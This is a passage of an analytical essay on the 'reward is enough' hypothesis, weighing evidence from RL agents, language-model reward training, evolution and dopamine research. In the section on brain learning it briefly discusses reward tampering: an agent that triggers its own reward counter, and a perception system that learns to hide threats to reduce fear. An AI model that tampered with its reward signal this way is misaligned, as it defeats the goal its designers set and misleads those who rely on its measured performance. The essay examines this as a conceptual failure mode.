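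A hypothetical example shows why reward favours this ability. Suppose one of six pairs of objects combines to give a reward of 1, and an agent can test one pair per attempt. An agent that forgets everything between attempts succeeds once in six attempts on average. An agent that remembers doesn't retest failed pairs, so it is equally likely to find the right pair on any of the six attempts. It can then repeat that pair, so it succeeds (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/6 = 3.5 times on average. Systematic experimentation brings more reward here because the rules are hidden and the agent gets repeated attempts.

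AdA therefore supports the idea that the ability to learn can itself arise from reward. But the researchers designed both the memory and the repeated attempts, which let agents earn more reward by learning quickly. The memory's design mattered, because agents that could attend to stored past experience adapted in this world, while agents with a simpler recurrent network couldn't. AdA also needed an automated curriculum, and for its first four billion steps it learned partly from a smaller agent that had itself learned from reward.

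### Learning rules discovered through reward

People also designed the rules by which AlphaZero and AdA changed their networks. In the 2025 *Nature* paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, including Silver and Singh, asked whether reward could produce such a rule.

Their method has two levels. At the lower level, many agents play different games. A second network, shared by all the agents, takes each agent's experience as input and produces targets for that agent's policy and predictions, and the agent is updated towards these targets. At the upper level, the researchers adjust the second network so that agents that follow its targets earn more reward. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so their use can depend on the targets the second network produces. The researchers found that these predictions tended to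 change sharply before important events, such as receiving a reward.

The learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered using 57 Atari games outperformed every existing rule on those games, including MuZero's. It also outperformed existing methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games whose levels vary from one attempt to the next, and would have placed third among more than 40 entries in a competition on the dungeon game NetHack. Neither ProcGen nor NetHack was used to discover the rule. When the researchers used 57 simple grid worlds instead of the Atari games, the resulting rule did much worse on Atari. This fits the prediction that more complex environments produce more capable agents, although both sets of environments are far simpler than a wood or a kitchen.

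The result weakens one form of Roitblat's objection. He argues that reward only selects among options that designers supply, but here the designers supplied a space of possible rules, and selection by reward found one that people had not thought of. The designers still chose the architecture of both networks, the general form of the updates and the method for improving the second network. They also told the agents to predict the value of actions, a standard human idea. The result therefore leaves open what reward can do without built-in help, although the help here was more general than a hand-written rule.

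### Why language models are a confounded test

The most capable systems trained on reward are language models, and many now reason, write programs and explore unfamiliar games. But these models, including GPT-6 Astra, begin with pre-training on human text, so their abilities may come from the text or from the reward. The people who wrote the text already had perception, social intelligence and the ability to plan. A model's success therefore can't show that reward was enough unless an experiment separates the two sources.

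DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closer than most systems to a test of the hypothesis. The Chinese company DeepSeek described it in January 2025 and in *Nature* that September. Companies usually train a pre-trained model on examples of good reasoning before they train it on reward. DeepSeek skipped this step and rewarded its model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, for correct answers to mathematics, programming and similar problems and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

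For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm scored each one by how many standard deviations its reward was from the group's average. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing about the mathematics.

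The model's accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, with 512 answers per step. The January preprint reported a final figure of 71.0%. Taking the most common of many answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work, try other methods and reconsider earlier steps. Its answers also mixed languages and were often hard to read. DeepSeek corrected this in a later model that did use examples in training.

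These abilities arose without a reward of their own, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the effect of the reward depended on the pre-trained model, which had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek reported that some of the web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the training data may have included examples of machine reasoning too. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes reconsidered its answers even before any training on reward. And when DeepSeek used reward to train smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, their results on AIME did not improve meaningfully.

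### Whether reward adds abilities or brings them out

Yang Yue and colleagues tried to separate the two sources in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They used pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, to compare models before and after training on reward. If reward training taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead even when both get hundreds of attempts.

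A made-up test with two problems shows how the measure can reverse a comparison.

| Model | Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on reward | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training on reward | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as likely to succeed on one attempt because it now solves problem A reliably. But it no longer uses the unusual approach that occasionally solved problem B.

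Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with several families of models and six training algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. In one comparison, a base model and a trained model each had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Both solved 19 problems, the base model alone solved another 4, and the trained model alone solved none. The base model also gave fairly high probability to the reasoning that the trained model produced. But training a model on solutions written by a stronger model extended the range of problems it could solve.

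A model given many attempts could succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read a sample of the base models' reasoning on the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution to most of them. Lucky guesses also can't explain the results in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

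Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) measured the problem more systematically by using another language model to judge the reasoning. When they counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, a model trained on reward stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every number of attempts they tried. The disagreement depends partly on how strictly researchers check the solutions.

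Another reply is that the training Yue and colleagues studied was too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. *ProRL* (2025) reports that the trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tasks where the original was already strong, the share of problems solved within many attempts stayed level or fell after training, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The original model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so this wasn't a test of reward on its own either.

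Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) removed the confound by controlling all the training data. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with a known number of steps. After pre-training on problems of up to 10 steps, training on reward with slightly harder problems improved the models even when they were allowed 128 attempts at each problem. Reward training on problems that were already easy, or far too hard, did not. The models could also apply their skills in another kind of story if it made up around 1% of the pre-training data, but not if it was almost absent.

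That experiment explains much of the disagreement. Training on reward can extend what a model can do, but mainly to problems slightly too hard for it, where it sometimes succeeds by combining skills it already has. A benchmark made up of such problems will show new abilities, while one the model can already mostly solve will show greater reliability.

The claim that reward training adds nothing new, because it only brings out "answers the base model could already produce", is meaningful only with a limit on *k*, the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would produce any proof. Similarly, AlphaZero before training could produce any sequence of legal moves. If a random player has 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns, the chance that it plays a particular sequence is about 1 in 10⁵⁹, and nobody would say that AlphaZero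 could already play that game and reward merely brought it out. Yue and colleagues set a limit on *k* and found that the training they examined mostly raised probabilities that were already above about one in a thousand. AlphaZero shows that reward can do far more, given a fast simulator, suitable opponents and tens of millions of games.

### When random rewards improve a model

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Stella Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with several rewards that had little or no connection to correct answers, then tested it on 500 mathematics problems.

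| What earned reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreeing with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Giving a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, because rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must have had the ability already. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the algorithm's limit on how much one update can multiply a token's probability. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a token at 85% can never reach its limit, which would be 102%. With random rewards, this imbalance strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason by writing code, which suited these problems, and random rewards increased the share of answers with code from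 65% to over 90%. Models from other families, such as Meta's Llama, gained little or got worse.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) suggested that memorization also contributed. Given the first 60% of a problem from this test set, the Qwen model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the problems in pre-training. It could not do this with newer problems. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved performance.

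These findings show that an improvement after training on reward isn't enough to prove that the reward caused it, though correct rewards still did best, so reward may not be useless. A convincing experiment needs a comparison with random rewards, more than one family of models, and problems that can't have been in the models' training data. Many studies from early 2025 used Qwen models and older test sets, so their results are weak evidence for the learning claim.

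### Whether prediction can count as reward

A defender could avoid the confound by treating pre-training as reward maximisation too. The model's action would be the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and its reward would be log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Pre-training maximises the sum of these rewards, so on this view language models have learned everything from reward.

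Treating prediction as reward is mathematically sound, but it changes the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues presented prediction as an alternative to reward and said it can't be enough for intelligence. If prediction counts as reward, it is no longer an alternative. Any training method that improves a number could qualify in the same way, so no method's success could count against the hypothesis.

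Prediction also lacks the features that make learning from reward distinctive. The model's predictions don't affect which text comes next, so it never has to explore or plan for later consequences. The best policy can also depend on how predictions are rewarded. If "the squirrel ate the" continues with "nut" 70% of the time and "acorn" 30% of the time, a reward of log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word, is highest on average when the model outputs those probabilities. A reward of 1 for guessing the right word is highest on average when the model always outputs "nut", which discards the information that "acorn" follows 30% of the time.

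The reward for prediction isn't quite as empty as a tailored reward, though. Its definition is one short formula that doesn't mention grammar or arithmetic, yet models learn both because they help to predict text. This suggests a claim similar to the demand claim, that predicting human text well requires many of the abilities of the people who wrote it. That claim has content because it could be false. But the models learn these abilities from an environment made of records of intelligent behaviour, so their success doesn't show whether an agent rewarded for food, cleanliness or pebbles would learn the same ones. Counting prediction as reward therefore gives us a different hypothesis and doesn't support the original one.

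### The attempt to learn without human data

A direct test would train an agent on reward in a rich environment with no human data. Silver and Sutton argued for moving in this direction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They wrote that high-quality human data was running out, and that imitating people could not take AI far beyond what people already know. They predicted that experience will become the main source of improvement and will eventually far exceed the human data that current systems use, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*.

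The essay describes agents that learn continually over months or years, act through more than conversation, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. Their rewards would come from the environment, such as a user's heart rate or an exam result. Silver and Sutton contrast these rewards with ratings people give an answer before anyone has tried it. For example, a rater may like a cake recipe, but someone who eats the cake can judge whether it worked. A footnote cites the reward-is-enough hypothesis and adds that the environment may include people, whose feedback the rewards may depend on.

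The essay's leading recent example, AlphaProof, used human data. This DeepMind program, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. That ratio supports the prediction about experience, but starting with human proofs leaves the same confound as in language models.

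Silver has since left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. His stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." Sequoia, one of the company's main investors, summarizes the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The announcement describes an agent that would learn from the consequences of its actions, acquiring everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs.

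Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported in June that it would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google. By September, its senior hires included Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on discovered learning rules and will run reinforcement learning, and Wojciech Czarnecki, one of the XLand researchers, who will oversee the science team. Kahn mentions no research results, and the company had not announced any by early October.

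If an agent of this kind learned language, planning and science without human data, that would be much stronger evidence for the learning claim than any language model could provide. The strength of the evidence would depend on the environment. Sequoia describes "a world built to teach it", and XLand shows how much a well-chosen series of tasks can contribute. An agent could also learn a great deal from the people who designed its simulated world, even if it never read anything they wrote. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the company could always blame its algorithm, simulator or amount of computation, unless it had said beforehand what each should achieve.

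## What evolution and animal brains show

No artificial agent has yet become generally intelligent without learning from human data, but animals became intelligent with no designer at all. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) takes this as proof that the hypothesis is scientifically valid, although it doubts that anyone could copy the process soon. The argument from nature runs as follows:

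1. Reproductive success can be treated as a reward.
2. Natural selection maximised that reward.
3. Intelligence resulted.
4. Therefore maximising a reward was enough to produce intelligence at least once.

Silver and colleagues similarly describe reproductive success as "one possible reward signal" behind natural intelligence, and add that artificial agents could pursue other rewards by methods other than mutation.

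### Fitness as a reward

We can treat reproductive success as a reward by thinking of an animal's genes as a policy, its life as an episode and its number of surviving offspring as the return. Suppose that forgetful squirrels leave 2 surviving offspring on average, that squirrels with a good memory leave 2.2, and that offspring take after their parents. The ratio of squirrels with a good memory to forgetful ones then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. If one squirrel in 1,000 has a good memory at the start, more than half have one after 73 generations.

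Silver and colleagues measure fitness by individual reproductive success, but selection can favour a gene that lowers its carrier's success if it helps relatives who share the gene. Belding's ground squirrels give alarm calls that attract predators to the caller, and females call more when they have relatives nearby. Suppose that calling leaves a squirrel with 0.4 fewer offspring on average and her full sister with one more. A sister's offspring is half as likely as her own to carry her gene for calling, so the extra one adds as many copies of the gene, on average, as 0.5 of her own offspring would. That is more than the 0.4 she loses, so the gene spreads. The reward in premise 1 therefore has to count copies of genes, which is possible but makes it odder to call the squirrel the agent.

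Premise 2 is too strong if "maximised" means that selection produces the highest possible success. Suppose squirrels leave 3 offspring each if they all store nuts and 2 each if they all steal. A lone thief among storers leaves 4, and a lone storer among thieves leaves 1. Thieves leave more offspring than storers whatever the others do, so stealing spreads, and average success falls from 3 to 2. Silver and colleagues can accept this, because they treat other agents as part of the environment and don't require agents to reach the optimum. Selection still favours whatever does best in the current conditions.

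### What selection needs besides a reward

Roitblat objects in his essay for TechTalks that selection can only choose among variants that already exist, and that mutation and the mixing of parents' genes have to supply them. If no squirrel has a good memory to begin with, multiplying the number of squirrels with good memories by 1.1 always gives zero. Similarly, a mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Its descendants might need millions of years to accumulate enough mutations, and even then they might adapt to cave life differently.

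Most beneficial mutations also die out by chance. If each copy of a new gene leaves an average of 1.1 copies in the next generation, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the gene dies out about 82% of the time.

Roitblat is right that reward alone creates nothing. But any trial-and-error learner needs a source of variation, and in reinforcement learning exploration provides it. Mutation contains no information about which changes will help, so it doesn't build in the solution as a tailored reward does. The argument from nature withstands this objection if premise 4 is that reward was enough *given* blind variation and a suitable environment.

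Evolution also shaped more than the agent as Silver and colleagues define it. They count an animal's body as part of its environment, but natural selection produced limbs and eyes along with brains. TechTalks points out that a robot that starts with limbs and cameras already contains prior knowledge.

A larger gap is that natural selection acts on populations over generations, while the learning claim is about an agent that learns from its own experience. A squirrel that discovers a safe hiding place doesn't pass the discovery on through its genes. B. F. Skinner treated natural selection and reinforcement as two forms of "selection by consequences" and extended the idea to language and culture. Glukhov objects that this stretches a theory beyond the area where experiments had confirmed it.

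Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, centres his 2021 post *Reward Is Not Enough* (which shares its title with Glukhov's essay) on this distinction. He considers it trivially true that maximising fitness over generations can produce perception and language, because people exist. The claim still has content, since life might have stayed simple forever. The evolution of people verifies the existential claim that *some* process of selection by reward can produce general intelligence, but it doesn't verify the learning claim.

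### Organisms that thrive without intelligence

Bacteria live in the same natural world as people and reproduce extremely well. In 1998, William Whitman and colleagues estimated that the Earth contains 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes, the single-celled organisms that include bacteria. If the natural world is a rich environment and reproduction is the reward, then getting reward in a rich environment doesn't always require intelligence.

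A defender can answer that a bacterium and a squirrel face different environments, because their bodies are part of those environments. A squirrel that behaved like a bacterium would starve. This reply saves the demand claim for squirrels, but it weakens the argument from nature, because evolution also selected the bodies, and most lineages evolved ones that never needed a large brain. Reproduction therefore demanded intelligence only for certain bodies in certain ways of life, not across the natural world as a whole.

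Even bacteria need some abilities, though. *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the gut, swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles. It finds food by tumbling less often when food is more concentrated than it was a few seconds earlier, so it needs a brief memory.

Biologists can test the narrower version of the demand claim. If harsh winters demand memory from animals that store food, populations with harsher winters should remember better. In 2002, Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared Alaskan and Colorado populations of black-capped chickadees, small birds that hide seeds. In captivity, the Alaskan birds stored more food, found it more efficiently and did better on tests of spatial memory, but not on a similar test that didn't depend on location. They also had a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain that spatial memory depends on.

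An ability should also disappear when the environment no longer requires it, if maintaining it takes resources. The Mexican tetra, a river fish, has several populations that live in dark caves and have lost their eyes. Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision accounts for 5% to 15% of a young fish's resting energy use.

These cases support the demand claim for single abilities in particular environments, but they don't show that any environment demands the whole range of human abilities. Bacteria make it hard to claim that rich environments "typically" do.

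### One success after an enormous number of trials

Whitman and colleagues also estimated that prokaryotes produce about 1.7 × 10³⁰ new cells a year. At that rate, they would produce about 6 × 10³⁹ cells in 3.5 billion years. AlphaZero, by comparison, learned chess from 44 million games.

Most of those cells had no chance of evolving a brain soon, so counting animals with neurons may be more relevant. In 2019, Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated that the world's soils contain about 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, tiny worms that typically have a few hundred neurons. If their numbers had been similar for 500 million years, with ten generations a year, about 2 × 10³⁰ would have lived. This figure is rough because nobody knows how many lived in the distant past.

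In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to reproduce the work of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Her central figure was about 10⁴¹ operations, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second about 3 quadrillion years. The estimate excludes the computing needed to simulate the environment.

TechTalks describes a dilemma in simulating evolution. Starting with the first life, about 4 billion years ago, would take the most computing power. Starting 8 million years ago would make the simulation shorter, but it would have to begin with millions of species that had evolved together. Anything less than a quantum-scale simulation would probably be inaccurate, according to the article.

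That guess sets the standard too high. An accurate replay of our own history would need enormous detail, but the hypothesis requires only some environment that demands intelligence. A reader's comment on the article makes a similar point, that a simulation could include only what affects the agent. Evolution also wasn't directed at producing intelligence, so a search aimed at it might need far fewer trials. So these numbers don't set a minimum, but they do show that evolution's success is very weak evidence for success "in practice" on any budget people could afford.

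The success may also have been lucky. Life might produce a species capable of science on half of all planets with life, or on only one in a billion. In both cases, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it happened, so we can't infer from our existence which figure is closer. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in 2012, along with evidence that partly avoids it. Octopuses and crows can both solve difficult problems, although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so their cleverness suggests that evolution reaches this level fairly readily. As far as anyone knows, grammar and science appeared in only one lineage, so we have no similar evidence for them.

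### Rewards that evolution built into animals

Silver and colleagues suggest that maximising fitness through evolution may explain a baby's brain, and that trial-and-error learning from an internal reward may explain how it becomes an adult's. The internal reward would promote fitness without being the same as fitness.

An internal reward is useful because fitness gives little feedback. A squirrel can learn from the taste of each bite, but its number of offspring is a single figure that arrives too late to learn from. The best internal reward for a species is the one that produces the highest average fitness, given how its members learn and the environments they meet. Evolution can improve a species' internal reward without foresight, by favouring squirrels whose tastes happen to lead them to learn good diets.

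The two rewards can diverge when the environment changes. A town squirrel that learns to raid bins for sweets may enjoy more pleasant tastes but leave fewer offspring. As it learns, it maximises the internal reward. A defender who attributes an animal's abilities to reward therefore has to specify which of the two rewards produced them.

Comparing the genome with the brain suggests that brains acquire much of their ability through learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. At one bit each, they could store more than 16,000 times as much as the genome. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes makes the same comparison and suggests that as much as 96% of the brain by volume may start out useless and learn everything from experience.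 He presents this as a working assumption, and he later said the post contained important errors.

The comparison supports Silver and colleagues' view that a rich environment requires learned knowledge, but it doesn't show that the brain learns this knowledge from reward. The genome's 750 megabytes are also more than enough for evolution to specify what each part of the brain should learn, and from what signal.

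### Parts of the brain that reward does not train

Byrnes argues that some parts of the brain must not learn from reward. He imagines a camper called Ned whose brain has been redesigned so that, after every bad experience, the whole brain changes to make such experiences rarer. Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards, he is less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Both changes reduce his fear but make him worse at avoiding spiders.

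This is reward tampering through perception, and it can happen because the fear depends on what Ned sees. An animal avoids the problem if its perception learns by predicting its next sensory input. Byrnes writes that low-level sensory processing seems to work this way, and that some higher-level systems seem to have a separate reward.

His other main example is a young songbird. While the bird sings, a better song should bring more reward. But when it decides whether to practise or look for food, practice should feel more rewarding the worse it sings, because a poor singer has more to gain. A single signal can't both rise and fall as the song improves, so Byrnes concludes that the two decisions need separate signals.

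One long-term reward could in principle govern both decisions. Suppose a bird forgoes food worth 30 units of reward to practise for a month, and so wins a mate worth 100. Practising then yields 70 more than not practising, and each better song matters only because it helps to win the mate. But a bird in its first year has never won a mate, so it can't have learned this from reward. Birds evolved a quicker way to learn. The separate signals are evidence against learning from a single reward within one lifetime, but not against the claim that singing well helps the bird reproduce.

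Byrnes also argues that learning can't begin without some fixed part that determines what counts as good. Nothing in an untrained network makes friendship better than an attack by a lion. If the part that computes reward could itself learn from that reward, it would learn to output as much reward as possible, like the pebble agent that triggers its own counter. Byrnes attributes this role mainly to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which have innate circuits. A mouse's brainstem, for example, has a circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* gives a similar account, in which evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

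Silver and colleagues can formally accept all of this, because the hypothalamus would belong to the environment and the agent may learn from predictions as well as from reward. But evolution built predictive learning into the squirrel's brain, much as EfficientZero's designers built it into their agent. Learning within an animal's lifetime is therefore evidence for reward combined with a well-designed learner. This is compatible with the demand claim, but it does not support a version of the learning claim in which reward alone is enough.

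An experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013 shows that an animal can strongly want something that has never rewarded it. Rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and they began to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies react as if they were short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had never been short of salt before and had always found the salty water unpleasant.

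*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* points out that a learner that knows its reward function only from past rewards would not do this. The behaviour still fits a reward that depends on the state of the body, so the experiment doesn't refute the idea that rats maximise reward. But it shows that rats can use information about what is rewarding that they could not have learned from past rewards.

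### Several drives and one number

Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have no single reward. Evolution has one objective, reproduction, but it produced organisms with many, including food, water, social contact and sex. Even the need for salt involves receptors on the tongue, signals from the gut and detectors that monitor the blood. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that one signal could not combine needs with such different timescales.

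They also discuss evidence that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, represents the value of different things in a common currency. In their view, this doesn't amount to a single objective, because the exchange rates change. For example, food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry, and water when it is thirsty.

But the exchange rate between needs can change under a single reward function. Metoyer's simulated agents, for example, received a reward equal to the fall in the sum of their squared needs. Suppose a squirrel has a hunger of 0.8 and a thirst of 0.2, and a meal or a drink reduces the matching need by 0.2. Eating earns 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28 and drinking earns 0.2² − 0² = 0.04, so food is worth seven times as much as water. If the squirrel instead has a hunger of 0.2 and a thirst of 0.8, the same formula makes water worth seven times as much as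 food.

Different timescales don't rule out a single reward either, because pain can carry a large penalty at each step. A list of drives doesn't show that an animal's choices break the axioms of consistent preference.

Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case about mechanism, because an animal's brain does seem to contain many signals, each of which trains or directs different behaviour. A formula that adds these signals up may describe the animal's choices without matching anything in its brain. They concede, however, that the single objective of reproduction led to organisms with these specialised signals. The signals therefore count against the idea that each animal learns from just one reward, but are compatible with the idea that one reward was enough for evolution.

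### How far dopamine fits a single reward

Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others, is the best candidate for a general reward signal in the brain. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* recounts how Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised that the results matched an algorithm Sutton had invented, called temporal difference learning. It learns from the reward prediction error:

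error = reward now + value now − previous value,

where "value" is the reward the animal still expects. If the juice is worth 1 and a flash of light always comes before it, a trained monkey should have the errors in the table.

| Event | Calculation | Error | What Schultz observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 | A burst of dopamine |
| The light flashes unexpectedly | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 | A burst |
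| Juice arrives after the light | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | No burst |
| Juice fails to arrive after the light | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | A dip below the usual level |

Later experiments suggest that the signal causes learning. Once rats expect sugar water after a sound, they normally learn little about a light added to the sound, because the sugar doesn't surprise them. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived, and the rats did learn about the light. In a review of such research, Stauffer describes brief dopamine responses as remarkably simple, because they code for the difference between received and predicted value. In *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, Schultz (2019) adds that the signal reflects how much the animal itself values a reward.

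This is strong evidence that animals learn partly by the kind of method Silver and colleagues have in mind, but weaker evidence for a single reward. As Vamplew and colleagues point out, dopamine signals an error in predicting reward, not the reward itself. A brain that computes reward from hunger, thirst and pain separately could use the same error signal.

Some findings don't fit the simple formula. While a monkey is still learning, the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice shrinks, but the formula predicts equal rates. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues explain this and other exceptions with a model in which one system predicts rewards such as juice and another learns the value of signals such as the light. Dopamine also affects behaviour directly. Animals deprived of forebrain dopamine stop looking for food and eventually starve, although they still swallow food placed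 in their mouths. Berke (2018), in *What does dopamine mean?*, asks how a cell that receives dopamine can tell whether to learn or to move.

Dopamine neurons also differ from one another, though not necessarily because they carry different rewards. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind reported that some dopamine neurons in mice respond as if the predicted reward were large and others as if it were small. Together, such neurons could represent the whole range of likely outcomes for a single reward.

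Other differences are harder to reconcile with one reward. In 2018, William Menegas and colleagues found that dopamine neurons connected to the rear of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, reinforce mice's avoidance of threats. Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) recorded dopamine neurons in zebra finches while playing a distorting sound over some of the birds' notes. Neurons connected to the song system became less active when a note was distorted, and more active when a note that was often distorted came out undistorted. Their activity reflected how the song compared with what the bird expected, without any food or drink involved. This is the separate signal for singing that Byrnes's argument requires.

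## Formulations that can be tested and defended

At least five exact claims could pass for the reward-is-enough hypothesis, and evidence that counts for or against one may not affect the others.

1. The representation claim: for every intelligent behaviour, some reward function makes that behaviour optimal.
2. The demand claim: take every pairing of an environment from a stated list with a simple reward from another list. In at least 90% of these pairs, every policy that comes within a stated margin of the best return has every ability on a third list.
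3. The unlimited learning claim: some single algorithm that starts without those abilities would acquire them from reward in every listed environment, given unlimited experience.
4. The budgeted learning claim: a named algorithm with no human data will acquire them within a stated budget of experience and computation.
5. The research claim: researchers will make more progress by having agents maximise a single reward than by giving each ability its own objective.

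The 90% replaces the word "typically" in "Reward is enough". Another figure would work if researchers fixed it in advance.

| Claim | What it rules out | What would count against it | Who holds something like it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Nothing, if the reward may be anything | Nothing | Silver and colleagues, who intend something stronger | It fits a furnace as well as a person |
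| Demand | High returns without the abilities, except in a few pairs | Policies that earn high returns without a listed ability in more than 10% of pairs | Silver and colleagues | Bacteria reproduce extremely well with almost none of the abilities |
| Unlimited learning | Abilities that no amount of trial and error can produce | A proof that no single algorithm succeeds in every listed environment | Marcus Hutter, in his theory of an ideal agent | Blind search could make it true |
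| Budgeted learning | Failure by the named algorithm within the budget | That failure | David Silver at Ineffable Intelligence, though without a published budget | The broadest systems so far relied on human data or on tasks selected to suit them |
| Research | Faster progress from separate objectives | A long period in which other approaches predict and achieve more | Silver and colleagues | Predicting text is also a single objective, and it has produced broader abilities |

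### A furnace that maximises reward

In the AIhub interview, Stephen Hanson suggested that a furnace would be maximising reward if people praised it for keeping a room warm. Richard Sutton replied that a heating system drives an error to zero and is told what to do, while a reward maximiser has to work that out.

This is a real difference, but it concerns how a system comes to behave as it does. The representation claim covers only the behaviour, and a suitable reward fits the furnace's behaviour perfectly. Sutton needs one of the learning claims to exclude the furnace.

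Sutton also said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", and that this ability comes in degrees. That is a proposal about what "intelligent" means, so it doesn't predict that a squirrel will have memory or that a robot will learn to talk.

### Listing the rewards and abilities

Chen warns that a definition is imprecise if it relies on words such as "broad", "deep" and "complex", because people can interpret them as they like. The term "rich environment" has the same fault. Listing the environments fixes this, but the abilities need definitions too.

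Sutton told Hanson, "You need a model in order to get a reward." He used "model" to mean something that takes a state and a way of behaving and gives the resulting state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers also use "world model" for programs that generate video, for learned simulators, and for systems that predict observations and actions together. A squirrel that expects to find nuts when it digs under an oak has a model in Sutton's sense, even if it couldn't generate a video of the wood. The claim that living in a wood requires a world model could therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

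Even with Sutton's definition, researchers would have to look for the information inside the agent, not just check whether its designers built in a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* notes that agents designed without a model can generalise across many tasks, and cites growing evidence that they learn one implicitly. The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows how to extract this information from an agent that is competent at many goals, but an agent with one reward may not need that competence.

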